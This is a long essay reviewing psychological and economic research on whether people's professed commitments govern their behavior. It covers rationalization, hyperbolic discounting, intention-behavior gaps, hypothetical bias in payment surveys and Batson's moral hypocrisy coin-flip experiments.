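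Studies of religious belief come closest to bridging the gap between small choices and life projects. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which many people accepted and justified reversed versions of their own answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. Their religious attitudes then moved a long way toward the false answers (d > 1). Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the changes. A false answer can therefore shift even religious convictions. But the studies measured attitudes, and someone who is vague about the afterlife may still fast, pray and go to church every week.

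The fourth step needs different evidence, because showing that an account is wrong doesn't reveal the true motive. Shoppers gained nothing by denying that position mattered. Their mistake fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their own behavior by guessing, as an outsider would, but it doesn't support Trivers, whose theory predicts mistakes that make the speaker look good. The debaters who came to believe in their assigned side are better evidence for him, and so are the nonvoters in Ansolabehere and Hersh's survey who said they had voted, if they believed what they said.

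### What people get right about their choices

Psychologists have often taken Nisbett and Wilson's work to mean that people know little about how they choose. The strongest recent evidence against this is Morris, Carlson and colleagues' *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers inferred from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared those weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was .80 in one study and .86 in another. It was .57 when the choices were between movies and people had to watch a trailer for one they had picked. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average guess was .44, and senior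 faculty, who were furthest off, guessed .32.

People might have managed this by drawing conclusions from their own choices, as an observer could. To test that explanation, Morris and colleagues showed each person in a new group the choices of one earlier participant and paid them to guess that participant's weights. The observers' guesses correlated less strongly with the weights than the original participants' reports had, by .17 for homes and .25 for movies, even though the original participants had earned no bonus for accuracy. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that observers can't see. They were worse at identifying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got the method fully right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

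These results don't contradict the stocking study, because everything Morris and colleagues asked about was in a table in front of the participants. They also told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and few people would be ashamed to admit caring about kitchens. Morris and colleagues say that in social choices people may prefer not to know what influences them, or not to reveal it.

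For life projects, the attributes that are hardest to report on accurately are the ones people don't like to list. Ruth could probably say how she weighs salary against location when comparing hospital jobs, but she might be less accurate about prestige. Researchers could test this by giving doctors a hundred pairs of jobs that vary in pay, prestige and the number of patients they would help. If doctors consistently reported giving less weight to prestige and more to patients than their choices showed, that would be direct evidence of the kind of error the story view predicts. If their reports were about as accurate as people's reports about homes, that would count heavily against the view, at least for choices between jobs.

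### Rationalizations that guide later choices

Cushman accepts that people often invent reasons after the fact and asks why they then come to believe them. He argues that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do without any reasoning, and usually guide it well. Someone who jumps back from a snake has not weighed any evidence. But if she then explains the jump by deciding that snakes are dangerous, she gains a true belief that she can use to plan her next walk. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction". It is a fiction because the belief didn't cause the jump, and useful because the belief can guide what she does later.

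He makes the same argument about culture. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because of a taboo, and most of the forbidden species are toxic. A woman who follows the custom might wrongly infer that she does so because the seafood is dangerous. That belief could then lead her to keep it from her baby and sick relatives too, which the taboo doesn't require.

Cushman and Velleman both think an invented reason can go on to govern conduct. Cushman proposes that the reason becomes one of the person's beliefs or desires and enters into later reasoning like any other, so his account, unlike Velleman's, doesn't depend on a desire to match a story. If Ruth comes to explain her application to medical school as a wish to help the sick, that wish could then affect which specialty she enters and whether she stays late.

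Some choice blindness experiments support this, as does the large literature on attitude change after acting. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that people later came to favor the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. Strandberg and colleagues found that arguing for a false answer strengthened the change in attitude. But Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes how much of this evidence holds up, and preferring a face for a few minutes is very different from organizing a life. Nor has anyone shown that people who rationalize more make better plans afterward, as they should if rationalization is useful in the way Cushman thinks.

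His theory also partly supports the story view. He thinks the desires people adopt in this way are useful because instincts, norms and habits already tend to serve survival and reproduction. A project that began as a rationalization of such influences should therefore seldom take people far from what they were already inclined to do, and should matter mainly in new situations. Cushman mentions that a person may keep Jewish dietary law to get along with religious peers, because they believe God asks it, or because it just feels right. Suppose someone starts keeping it to get along with peers and comes to believe that God asks it. Years later, on a work trip to a city where nobody knows them, that belief gives them a reason to refuse pork even though their peers would never find out.

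## The case that projects govern only in part and under certain conditions

Ruth might keep to her policy of never drinking the night before a hospital shift for months, then break it one Monday. The governance view explains well why she kept to it, and the story view explains why she broke it. Someone who holds the partial view has to explain both with the same causes and predict when she will keep to the policy and when she will break it.

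### Why Monday's choice differs from Saturday's

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people sincerely prefer their long-term aims from a distance and then, for a short time, sincerely prefer the temptation. The review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Cheever, who plans in the morning to work that evening and then spoils the plan by drinking in the afternoon.

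Ainslie traces such changes of mind to hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing delayed rewards that follows this formula:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is what the reward would be worth if it came immediately, D is the delay, k measures the person's impatience, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. Suppose k is 1 per day, and Ruth would value a drink on Monday evening at 60 when it came and a clear head for her Tuesday evening shift at 100. On Saturday evening the drink is two days away, so it is worth 60/3 = 20. The clear head is three days away and worth 100/4 = 25, so Ruth resolves to stay sober. By Monday evening the drink is worth 60 and the clear head only 100/2 = 50, so she drinks. Her ranking changed that morning, half a day before the drink, although she had learned nothing new.

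Such a reversal wouldn't happen to someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage per day. Each passing day would raise the value of both rewards in the same proportion, so whichever was worth more on Saturday would still be worth more on Monday. Ainslie first studied these reversals in pigeons, but people show them too. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) found that office workers who had chosen a healthy snack a week ahead often switched to an unhealthy one when the snack arrived. Other formulas can also produce reversals, so this evidence supports Ainslie's general idea better than his exact curve.

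According to Ainslie, people who discount this way can still resist temptation by making personal rules, which work like bargains between their present and later selves. Suppose Ruth works four evenings in a row, from Tuesday to Friday, and could drink on the night before each shift. If she decides about each night separately, she will drink every time. But she may see Monday as a test case and expect that if she drinks then, she will drink on the other nights too. Her choice is then between four drinks and four clear heads. On Monday evening the drinks are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to her, and the clear heads are worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so she stays sober. With only three shifts ahead, the drinks would be worth more, at 110 against 108.3.

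Ruth would most like to drink tonight and stay sober on the other nights, but she can't force her later selves to cooperate. She holds back because a lapse tonight would be evidence about what she will do tomorrow. If she stops expecting to keep her rule against drinking, she has less to gain from keeping it on any particular night, so a single lapse can lead her to abandon it. Bratman has objected that tonight's choice may be evidence about later choices without causing them, in which case it gives her no reason to abstain. Ainslie can answer that tonight's choice does affect later ones, because it affects Ruth's confidence in the rule, which helps her keep it.

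Ainslie's account also explains why someone might follow a creed in one part of life and not in another. "Never before a shift" is easier to keep than "drink sensibly", because Ruth can't argue with herself about whether she has broken it. Someone who has resolved to live for justice, and nothing more specific, can lapse every day without noticing. People who keep failing in one area may also stop applying their rule there to protect it elsewhere. A devout man, for example, might fast strictly but give up on controlling his temper.

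### How often intentions lead to action

Temptation is only one reason people don't do what they intend. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't, since relatively few act without intending to. This fits the partial view well because it suggests that an intention is often necessary for a new course of action but rarely sufficient by itself.

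Intentions correlate with later behavior at about r = .53 across 422 studies that Sheeran and Webb cite. But people may, for example, intend to exercise because they already do. To test whether intentions cause behavior, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment and succeeded in strengthening their intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 on average and behavior by d = 0.36. The experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more. Another 15 experiments barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) but still changed behavior by d = 0.20, so some of the 0.36 probably came from other effects of the treatments, such as greater confidence.

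Later reviews of experiments on health found similar or smaller effects. Eleven experiments on exercise changed intentions by d = 0.45 but exercise by only 0.15. Twenty-five experiments on exercise or diet changed intentions by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41. Webb and Sheeran found larger effects when researchers measured behavior objectively, which suggests that people weren't merely reporting better behavior. The effects were smaller when the follow-up lasted more than about eleven weeks, which is a worse sign for projects meant to last a lifetime.

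Whether an intention lasts seems to matter more than how certain people feel about it. In research that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behavior at .60 when they were stable and .27 when they were not. In another study, intentions to eat healthily that had stayed the same for six months predicted changes in diet six years later. Life projects should be among the most stable aims people have, so results for typical intentions may underestimate their effect on behavior, though many projects are vaguer than an intention to eat healthily.

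### Plans and deposits

The German psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes an intention to reach a goal from a plan that specifies when and how to act on it. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe such plans as linking a situation, the if-part, to a response, the then-part. Ruth could turn "I'll drink less" into "If someone offers me wine before a shift, then I'll ask for water." When the offer comes, she is more likely to recognize it as the moment to act, and the response comes to mind with little thought.

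A 2006 analysis of 94 studies found that people who made if-then plans were more successful than people who had only the intention (d = 0.65). *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found average effects between d = 0.27 and d = 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans helped more when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the plan and put it in if-then form. The effect of motivation is hard to explain on the story view, because if people's goals had no influence on what they did, a plan should help those who care little about the goal as much as those who care a lot.

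Plans may do less for behavior that people have to repeat for years. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) studied 877 people at a private gym, asking some to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks and the rest to record their past visits. The planners didn't go more often than the others. Picking times without linking a situation to a response is a weak version of Gollwitzer's method, but it is closer to what people do when they plan on their own.

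A person who expects to change their mind can set up a penalty for doing so in advance. Economists call this a commitment device. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank's staff approached 2,000 smokers and offered a randomly chosen 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest. Customers could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. If they then failed or skipped a urine test for nicotine, the bank gave all their savings to charity.

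Nearly three-quarters of those 781 smokers said they wanted to quit at some point, but only 83 (11%) opened an account. These 83 deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and two-thirds of them failed to quit. Even so, smokers who got the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months than a control group. At twelve months the bank ran a surprise test with no savings at stake, and the difference was between 3.4 and 5.7 points, depending on how the researchers counted people who weren't tested. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed.

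So some people know that they can't rely on their future preferences and will put up money to constrain them. Smokers who already avoided places that made them want to smoke were more likely to open an account, as Ainslie would expect. It is less clear why the other 89% didn't open one. They may have wanted to quit only vaguely, overestimated their willpower, or had good reason not to lock up scarce money.

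The evidence that the account itself made people quit is weaker. In the largest wave of the experiment, 24% of the account holders who took the twelve-month test passed it, compared with 18% of the people who had turned the account down and 14% of the control group. Because far more people refused the account than accepted it, most of the difference between the offered group and the control group came from people who never had one. Either the offer alone encouraged some of them to quit, or part of the difference was due to chance. Giné and colleagues also disclose that two of the three researchers had ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

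### Aiming to be about as good as other people

Ainslie and Gollwitzer both assume that people who fall short of their ideals were trying to meet them. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts this. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), he suggests that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, whatever standard they profess. His example is Max, an ethics professor who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong, defends this view in class and then has a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. Max has concluded that nearly everyone, himself included, behaves worse than he used to think, and he continues to behave about as well as the people around him, so his will hasn't failed.

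Schwitzgebel proposes identifying what people are aiming at by looking at how they adjust their behavior. A student who is aiming for a B+ will work harder after a C+ and ease off after an A. One who is disappointed by the C+ but changes nothing was only hoping for a B+. By the same test, people who aim to match their peers should behave better when they learn that others behave well, and worse when they learn that others behave badly.

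There is some evidence that people adjust their behavior to what others do. When the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest asking visitors not to take wood, 1.7% took some. When the signs said that many past visitors had taken wood, 8% did. As Schwitzgebel points out, 92% still took nothing, so most visitors may have been following a fixed rule against stealing. He also notes doubts about whether some research on peer influence replicates, and he offers his idea only as a conjecture.

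Another difficulty is that most people believe they are morally better than average. If they were aiming for the average, they should relax until they no longer believed this. Schwitzgebel replies that people flatter themselves, and that we should look at how they actually adjust. But people can only adjust to where they think they stand, so he needs to explain how they keep to the average while believing they are above it.

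Schwitzgebel's and Ainslie's ideas can be tested because they lead to different predictions about Max. If Max is giving in to temptation, he should regret the cheeseburger, be glad if the cafeteria stopped serving meat, and perhaps pay a deposit that he would lose by eating it. If he is aiming to match his peers, he should feel no regret and want neither measure, but he should eat less meat once most of his colleagues do. Max's professed ideal has little influence on his lunch in either case, but anyone trying to change what he eats would need to know whether to work on Max or on his colleagues.

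### Could any result count against the partial view?

A critic can complain that the partial view fits every possible finding. If people live up to their projects, the conditions were right, and if they don't, the conditions were wrong. The complaint is fair unless defenders name the conditions in advance and measure them separately from the conduct. They can't, for example, decide that an act was too costly because someone failed to do it. The research on intentions suggests five conditions under which a project should have more influence:

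- Something reminds the person of the project when they have to act. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they also had to attend to something else.
- Acting on the project costs little in money, time and effort. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behavior less well among poorer people, possibly because the same goal is harder for them to reach.
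- The project supplies a clear rule. People given a specific goal perform better than people told to do their best.
- Other people can see whether the person acts. In 138 experiments on keeping track of progress, the effect was larger when people recorded their progress or made it public. An audience for the intention alone may do harm, however. Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) found that when others noticed an intention tied to someone's identity, the person was less likely to carry it out, apparently because they already felt they had earned the identity.
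- Existing habits don't pull the other way. Webb and Sheeran found that changing intentions had less effect on behavior that people could easily do out of habit.

The evidence for the habit condition is mixed. Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, pooled 267 studies and found that habits and intentions each predicted behavior. Habits predicted it better where people had more chance to form them, but intentions predicted it no worse there than elsewhere. These studies were mostly correlational, so they don't overturn the experimental result. Still, a defender of the partial view should be less confident about habits than about cost.

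Not all five conditions help distinguish the partial view from the story view, because the story view also predicts that people will act on a project when doing so is easy and others are watching. Private cases are therefore the most informative. Suppose researchers find people who say they live to help the poor, along with otherwise similar people who don't. They offer both groups an easy, anonymous way to give, and remind a random half of each group about poverty just beforehand.

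If the partial view is right, the reminder will increase giving more among those who profess the project. If the two groups give the same amount as each other with or without the reminder, even though giving is cheap and the request is clear, the partial view is wrong about that project and the result supports the story view. If the reminder increases giving equally in both groups, reminders work but professing the project doesn't add to their effect. The partial view would also be wrong if people who profess the project gave much more than the others whether or not anyone reminded them, and kept doing so as giving became expensive and inconvenient. That result would favor the governance view.

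## How well people's statements predict choices with real costs

### Attitudes and single acts

In the early 1930s, when many Americans were openly prejudiced against Chinese people, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask whether these places would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92% said no. He also wrote to places the three had never visited and got much the same answers, so the visits hadn't caused the negative answers.

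LaPiere's 1934 study is weak evidence that attitudes don't predict behavior, though psychologists often cited it as proof. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and about half the places never replied. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met a pleasant, well-dressed couple, often with a white professor beside them. Refusing by letter also avoided the awkward scene of turning them away in person. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere's point was that a questionnaire could fail to measure an attitude, by which he meant a tendency to act in a certain way. People also behaved better than they said they would, so the gap he found isn't hypocrisy in the usual sense.

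In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies that had measured attitudes and behavior in the same people. The correlations were seldom above .30 and often close to zero. He concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or only weakly related to actions than closely related. Frymier and Nadler (2017) write in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* that his conclusion caused "a real fracas among scholars".

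Later reviews were more favorable. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), pooled 88 studies that measured attitudes before behavior and found an average correlation of .38 between the two. If half of people favor something and half act on it, that means 69 in 100 of those in favor act, compared with 31 in 100 of the rest. Attitudes predicted behavior better when people were certain of them, had held them steadily or had formed them through direct experience. But Kraus also found higher correlations in studies that relied on self-reported behavior, and such reports can be false, as they were for the nonvoters who claimed to have voted.

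How well attitudes predict an act also depends on the act. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a review of 797 studies, reports an average correlation of .41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure, and .30 when both are well above average. *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (Wallace, 1993) found that attitudes are better at predicting whether people approach or avoid something than whether they help or harm others, so a person's moral creed may be a relatively poor predictor of their conduct.

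Attitudes often predicted behavior poorly, in large part because studies compared a broad attitude with a narrow act. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-behavior relations*, found strong relations only when the attitude and the behavior concerned at least the same action and the same target. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) tested this by asking women about birth control and checking two years later whether they had used the pill. Attitudes toward birth control in general correlated with pill use at only .08, but attitudes toward using the pill in the next two years correlated at .57.

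### Many acts together

A life project is about as broad as an attitude can be, so it should predict any single act badly, though it may still predict many acts taken together. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen (1974) asked students how they felt about religion and which of 100 religious acts they had performed, such as praying before meals. The correlation between attitude and a single act averaged about .14, while the correlation between attitude and the total number of acts was between .6 and .7.

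The reason is that every act has causes of its own. A devout student may skip grace because she is eating with atheists, and a lukewarm one may give to a church because a friend asked. These influences differ from one act to the next and partly cancel out in a total, while the attitude keeps pushing in the same direction. If every act counts equally, the correlation R between an attitude and the total is:

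R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Suppose an attitude correlates at .15, on average, with a single act, and the acts correlate at .05, on average, with one another. The attitude then correlates at .39 with the total of ten acts and .61 with the total of a hundred.

The students reported their own behavior, which probably raised the figures. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman (1976) avoided this problem by watching what people did. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a New England town, then over the following months gave them chances to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. Attitudes correlated with single acts at .29 on average and with an index of all 14 acts at .62. The sample was small, but the pattern fits the formula.

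This is some of the best evidence that broad commitments correlate with broad patterns of conduct. But a total score can hide the acts that matter most. Kalmus's friend, who took reusable bottles on long flights, would score well on an index that gave a bottle the same weight as a flight. So someone's commitments could predict how many good acts they perform, yet predict little about the few that require a large sacrifice.

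### What consistent choices reveal

Economists usually prefer to study what people buy. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on observed choices alone, without assumptions about what goes on in buyers' minds. A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from such choices. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the bundle they bought.

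Samuelson's weak axiom requires these rankings not to contradict each other. Suppose a person buys bundle x at prices p when bundle y costs no more. If they buy y at some other prices q, then x must cost more than y at those prices. In symbols, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p:

if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y

Suppose Anna divides $90 a month between restaurant meals and mosquito nets for a malaria charity. In March another donor pays half the cost of each net. In April that offer ends and the restaurant halves its prices.

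| | Meal | Net | 4 meals and 1 net | 1 meal and 4 nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $20 | $10 | $90 (bought) | $60 |
| April | $10 | $20 | $60 | $90 (bought) |

In March Anna bought the bundle with four meals when she could have bought the one with four nets and had $30 left over, so her choice reveals a preference for the bundle with four meals. In April her choice reveals the opposite preference. No single ranking of the two bundles fits both months, so her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

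The axiom assumes that Anna's preferences stayed the same, so economists could be wrong to call her irrational for violating it. If she heard a talk about malaria at the end of March and decided to devote herself to fighting it, we would expect her purchases to violate the axiom. Inconsistent purchases can be a sign that a project has begun to govern what someone does.

Consistent purchases are equally hard to interpret. If Anna had bought four nets in both months, her choices would fit a ranking with nets near the top. But she would rank nets that high whether she wanted to save children, obey God or see her name on the charity's list of donors.

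James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) showed that selfish and generous people can both choose consistently, so consistency reveals little about their aims. They had 176 people divide tokens between themselves and a stranger while varying what it cost to give. About 90% chose consistently, by a stricter test than Samuelson's. Nearly a quarter kept everything, others always split the money evenly, and a few gave the tokens to whoever would get most from them. To find out which aim Anna has, a researcher would need to change something that affects only one of the possible aims, for instance by keeping her name off the list. Philosophers also dispute whether even consistent choices show what a person really wants.

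### Imagined money and real money

A clean coastline has no market price, so economists have to ask people what it is worth to them. The issue became urgent after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989 and lawyers had to put a price on the damage. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) describe two extreme positions on such surveys. Some researchers and officials take the answers as truthful, while others want to scale them down or ignore them.

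The choices people report for an imagined case may differ from those they make when the consequences are real, a difference called hypothetical bias. Researchers usually measure this by asking one group what they would pay for something and giving a similar group a chance to pay for it. If the first group offers $15 on average and the second pays $10, the ratio of stated to actual payment is 1.5, where a ratio of 1 means no bias.

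John List and Craig Gallet (2001) pooled 29 studies of this kind. Later reviews include *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues), *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020). The university's news release on Penn and Hu's results, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), gives their average.

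| Review | Studies | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | about 3 | not given |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | about 2 | not given |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few studies found very large ratios. Ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, and the largest in Murphy and colleagues' data is 25. Their ten highest ratios average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. The claim that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three is therefore true of the mean but misleading about the typical study, where the overstatement is closer to a third. Murphy and colleagues warn against simply dismissing the extreme cases, though they couldn't find what those cases had in common.

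They did find more bias when people named larger sums. Their model predicts almost none for a stated value of $10 and a ratio of 2 for $32.50. This suggests people's statements are least reliable when most is at stake. But some of the pattern would appear even if stakes made no difference, because anyone who exaggerates a lot will have both a high stated value and a high ratio.

The kind of good may matter too. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes a pair of experiments by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a morally neutral voucher. The two economists think people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and in a survey they can do so for free. Another experiment described in the same paper found more bias for planting trees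 in public places than for a private good. The larger reviews don't clearly show this difference. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio is 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones.

### Recent doubts about both sides

Several recent studies found no significant difference, on average, between paid and unpaid choices about taking risks or waiting for money. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that economists can't conclude from this that real money is unnecessary, because whatever an experiment is testing can affect paid and unpaid choices differently even when their averages are the same.

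Suppose researchers test whether a reminder about poverty increases giving. With imaginary money, people give $4 without the reminder and $6 with it. With real money, they give $5 either way. Both average $5, but the reminder affects only the imaginary gifts. Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments and found that comparing averages often led to the wrong conclusion about such effects, sometimes even about their direction. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, also challenge the studies that found little or no difference between imaginary and real choices.

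*Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,195 people that compared real and imaginary gifts in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. Answers clustered around an equal split when the money was imaginary and varied more when £1 was at stake. The same happened in a repeat with £5. Economists had generally expected real money to make people more careful and their choices less scattered. One explanation for the opposite result is that people asked about an imaginary case give the answer they think is fair, and most of them agree on what that is. Their statements would then be better evidence of a shared ideal than of who will act on it.

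### Getting more accurate answers

The simplest way researchers have found to reduce hypothetical bias is to use a "cheap talk" script, in which they tell people that respondents often overstate what they would pay and ask them not to. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's 2018 review this cut the gap between stated and actual payments by 41%. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that the script lowered stated values by about 20%. The two figures are compatible. If people say $20 and would pay $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers their answer to about $16, a 20% reduction.

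Another method is to ask people who say they would pay how certain they are, and to count only the confident ones. This removed 99% of the gap in the 2018 review, but Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that it can also overcorrect. Researchers have to decide how certain people must be to count, and they can't tell whether they chose the right cutoff without real payments to compare with.

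Surveys also reduced the gap by 95% when they were consequential, meaning that respondents believed their answers might affect what happens. Vossler and colleagues combined theory with field experiments and concluded that people can answer truthfully about public goods without paying on the spot, provided they think they have more than a slim chance of influencing policy. These results are promising but rest on fewer studies than the averages above. Only 17 of the 463 comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected used an explicit question about consequences.

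Murphy and colleagues compared results within nine studies that tried some remedy for overstatement. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 5.42 without the remedy and 1.59 with it, and the medians were 2.66 and 1.18. People can evidently predict what they would pay more accurately than they do when a survey simply asks them.

### Where statements predict well

In some settings there is little bias to remove. List (2026) surveyed 400 people at a sports card show using the kind of anonymous counting method that Koller and colleagues used for littering. An estimated 26% would pay $50 for a particular card. In a real auction, 22% bid at least that much. The winner paid only the second-highest bid, so bidders had no reason to bid less than the card was worth to them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the counting method is imprecise and could have missed a modest gap.

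People may state the price they would accept for something more accurately than the price they would pay. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, asked people how much money they would accept for a container of honey and found no significant difference between real and imaginary offers. Most earlier studies of selling prices also found no such difference, or a smaller one than in studies of what people would pay.

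Surveys also predict trade-offs better than they predict whether people will act at all. Haghani and colleagues looked at choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in features such as price and quality. Many of these experiments accurately predicted how much of one feature people would give up to get more of another, but not how many people would buy anything. In health care, Matthew Quaife and colleagues (2018) also found that choice experiments were weak at predicting whether people would act. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up a treatment or service but only 34% of those who didn't.

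This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that people know how they weigh the features of a home. Someone may likewise be right that they care more about global poverty than about the local opera house, but wrong about how much they would give to either.

### How the three views fare

The median ratios give the governance view some support. If people followed through on their projects as well as they do in the typical study of payments, someone who said they would give $1,400 to a cause would give about $1,000. But that average could mean that everyone gives 71% of what they promised, or that 71% of people give the full amount and the rest give nothing. About 86% of Atozou and colleagues' comparisons used different people for the real and imaginary payments, so they can't distinguish these cases. Attitude studies do follow the same people, but with a correlation of around .4, there could be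 many people whose professed views have no effect on what they do.

The story view explains why people overstate what they would give to wildlife and why imaginary gifts cluster around the fair split. The version in which people deceive themselves is less able to explain why the remedies work. If people believed their inflated answers, asking how sure they were shouldn't help so much. Ordinary exaggeration explains this better, since people can stop exaggerating when they have a reason to. The story view also doesn't explain why LaPiere's hotels and restaurants treated the couple better than their letters suggested, unless the people who replied were trying to please prejudiced customers.

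The partial view fits the attitude research best. Attitudes predict behavior better when they are stable and specific and when the act is easy, much as the view's defenders would expect. This support is limited, though, because researchers identified many of these conditions by sorting existing studies. Reviews that sorted studies of hypothetical bias in the same way have disagreed about whether students exaggerate more than other people and whether public goods produce more bias than private ones.

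All three views also rest on extrapolation, because most of the payment studies concern goods like strawberries and baseball cards rather than life projects. People who have organized their lives around a cause have had years to learn what they will give up for it, so they may predict their own choices better than shoppers do. But they also have more reason to exaggerate. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could ask committed supporters of a cause whether they would give up various sums for it, from a few dollars to a month's pay, and later offer them the same choices for real.

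## Whether people want to be moral or to appear so

Someone who tells a survey that they would give $15 to a wildlife campaign, and then gives $10, may have wanted to help but balked at the price, or may only have wanted to sound generous. Psychologists call the motive to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral "moral hypocrisy", and the motive to actually be moral "moral integrity". Most of the time both motives lead to the same conduct, because being fair is the easiest way to look fair. To separate them, researchers need a situation in which people can look fair without being fair, such as flipping a coin with no one watching.

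### A coin flipped in private

*In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by the University of Kansas psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, describes three small studies of 80 female students. Sie (2015) describes this kind of experiment in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. The experimenters told each student that she and another participant would each do one of two tasks. One was easy and gave whoever did it a chance to win $30 in a raffle, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The student alone decided who would do which, and the other participant would never know that anyone had chosen.

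In Study 1 the experimenters didn't mention morality. Of the 20 students, 16 gave themselves the better task, and only one later said that doing so was moral. These students were selfish but hardly hypocritical, since they admitted they hadn't done the right thing.

In Study 2 the experimenters mentioned to each student that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and they left the student a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of them ended up with the better task. A fair coin would produce nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time. Nine of the ten students who didn't flip also took the better task, so the other participants gained nothing from the coin.

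About five of the ten students who flipped the coin should have won the better task fairly, so about four of the five losers took it anyway. By this estimate, four of the 20 students cheated, while nine took the better task without flipping, so open selfishness was about twice as common as hypocrisy. In Study 3, the experimenters proposed an assignment, and students were more likely to accept it when it gave them the better task.

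The students also rated how moral their decision had been, from 1 to 9. Among those who took the better task, the ones who had flipped the coin gave themselves 7.11 on average and the others 3.56. Honest winners could have produced most of this difference, so it doesn't establish that cheaters had convinced themselves they were being fair. If five of the nine flippers won honestly and rated themselves 9, the other four needed to average only 4.75 for the group to average 7.11.

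Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, checked this by secretly watching students flip the coin. Those who cheated rated themselves 5.56 on average, against 3.89 for those who took the better task without flipping, so honest winners don't account for the whole difference. The researchers also found no support for the idea that students cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards. Students who described themselves as more morally responsible were no more likely to act morally, even after the researchers allowed for honest wins.

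### What a mirror changed

A cheater might feel fair by confusing the sides of the coin, for instance by deciding after the flip that tails meant the better task. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, ruled this out by labeling the sides, but the results were just as lopsided. They then had students decide in front of a mirror, which earlier research had found makes people compare their conduct with their standards. This time half of those who flipped got the better task, as expected from a fair coin.

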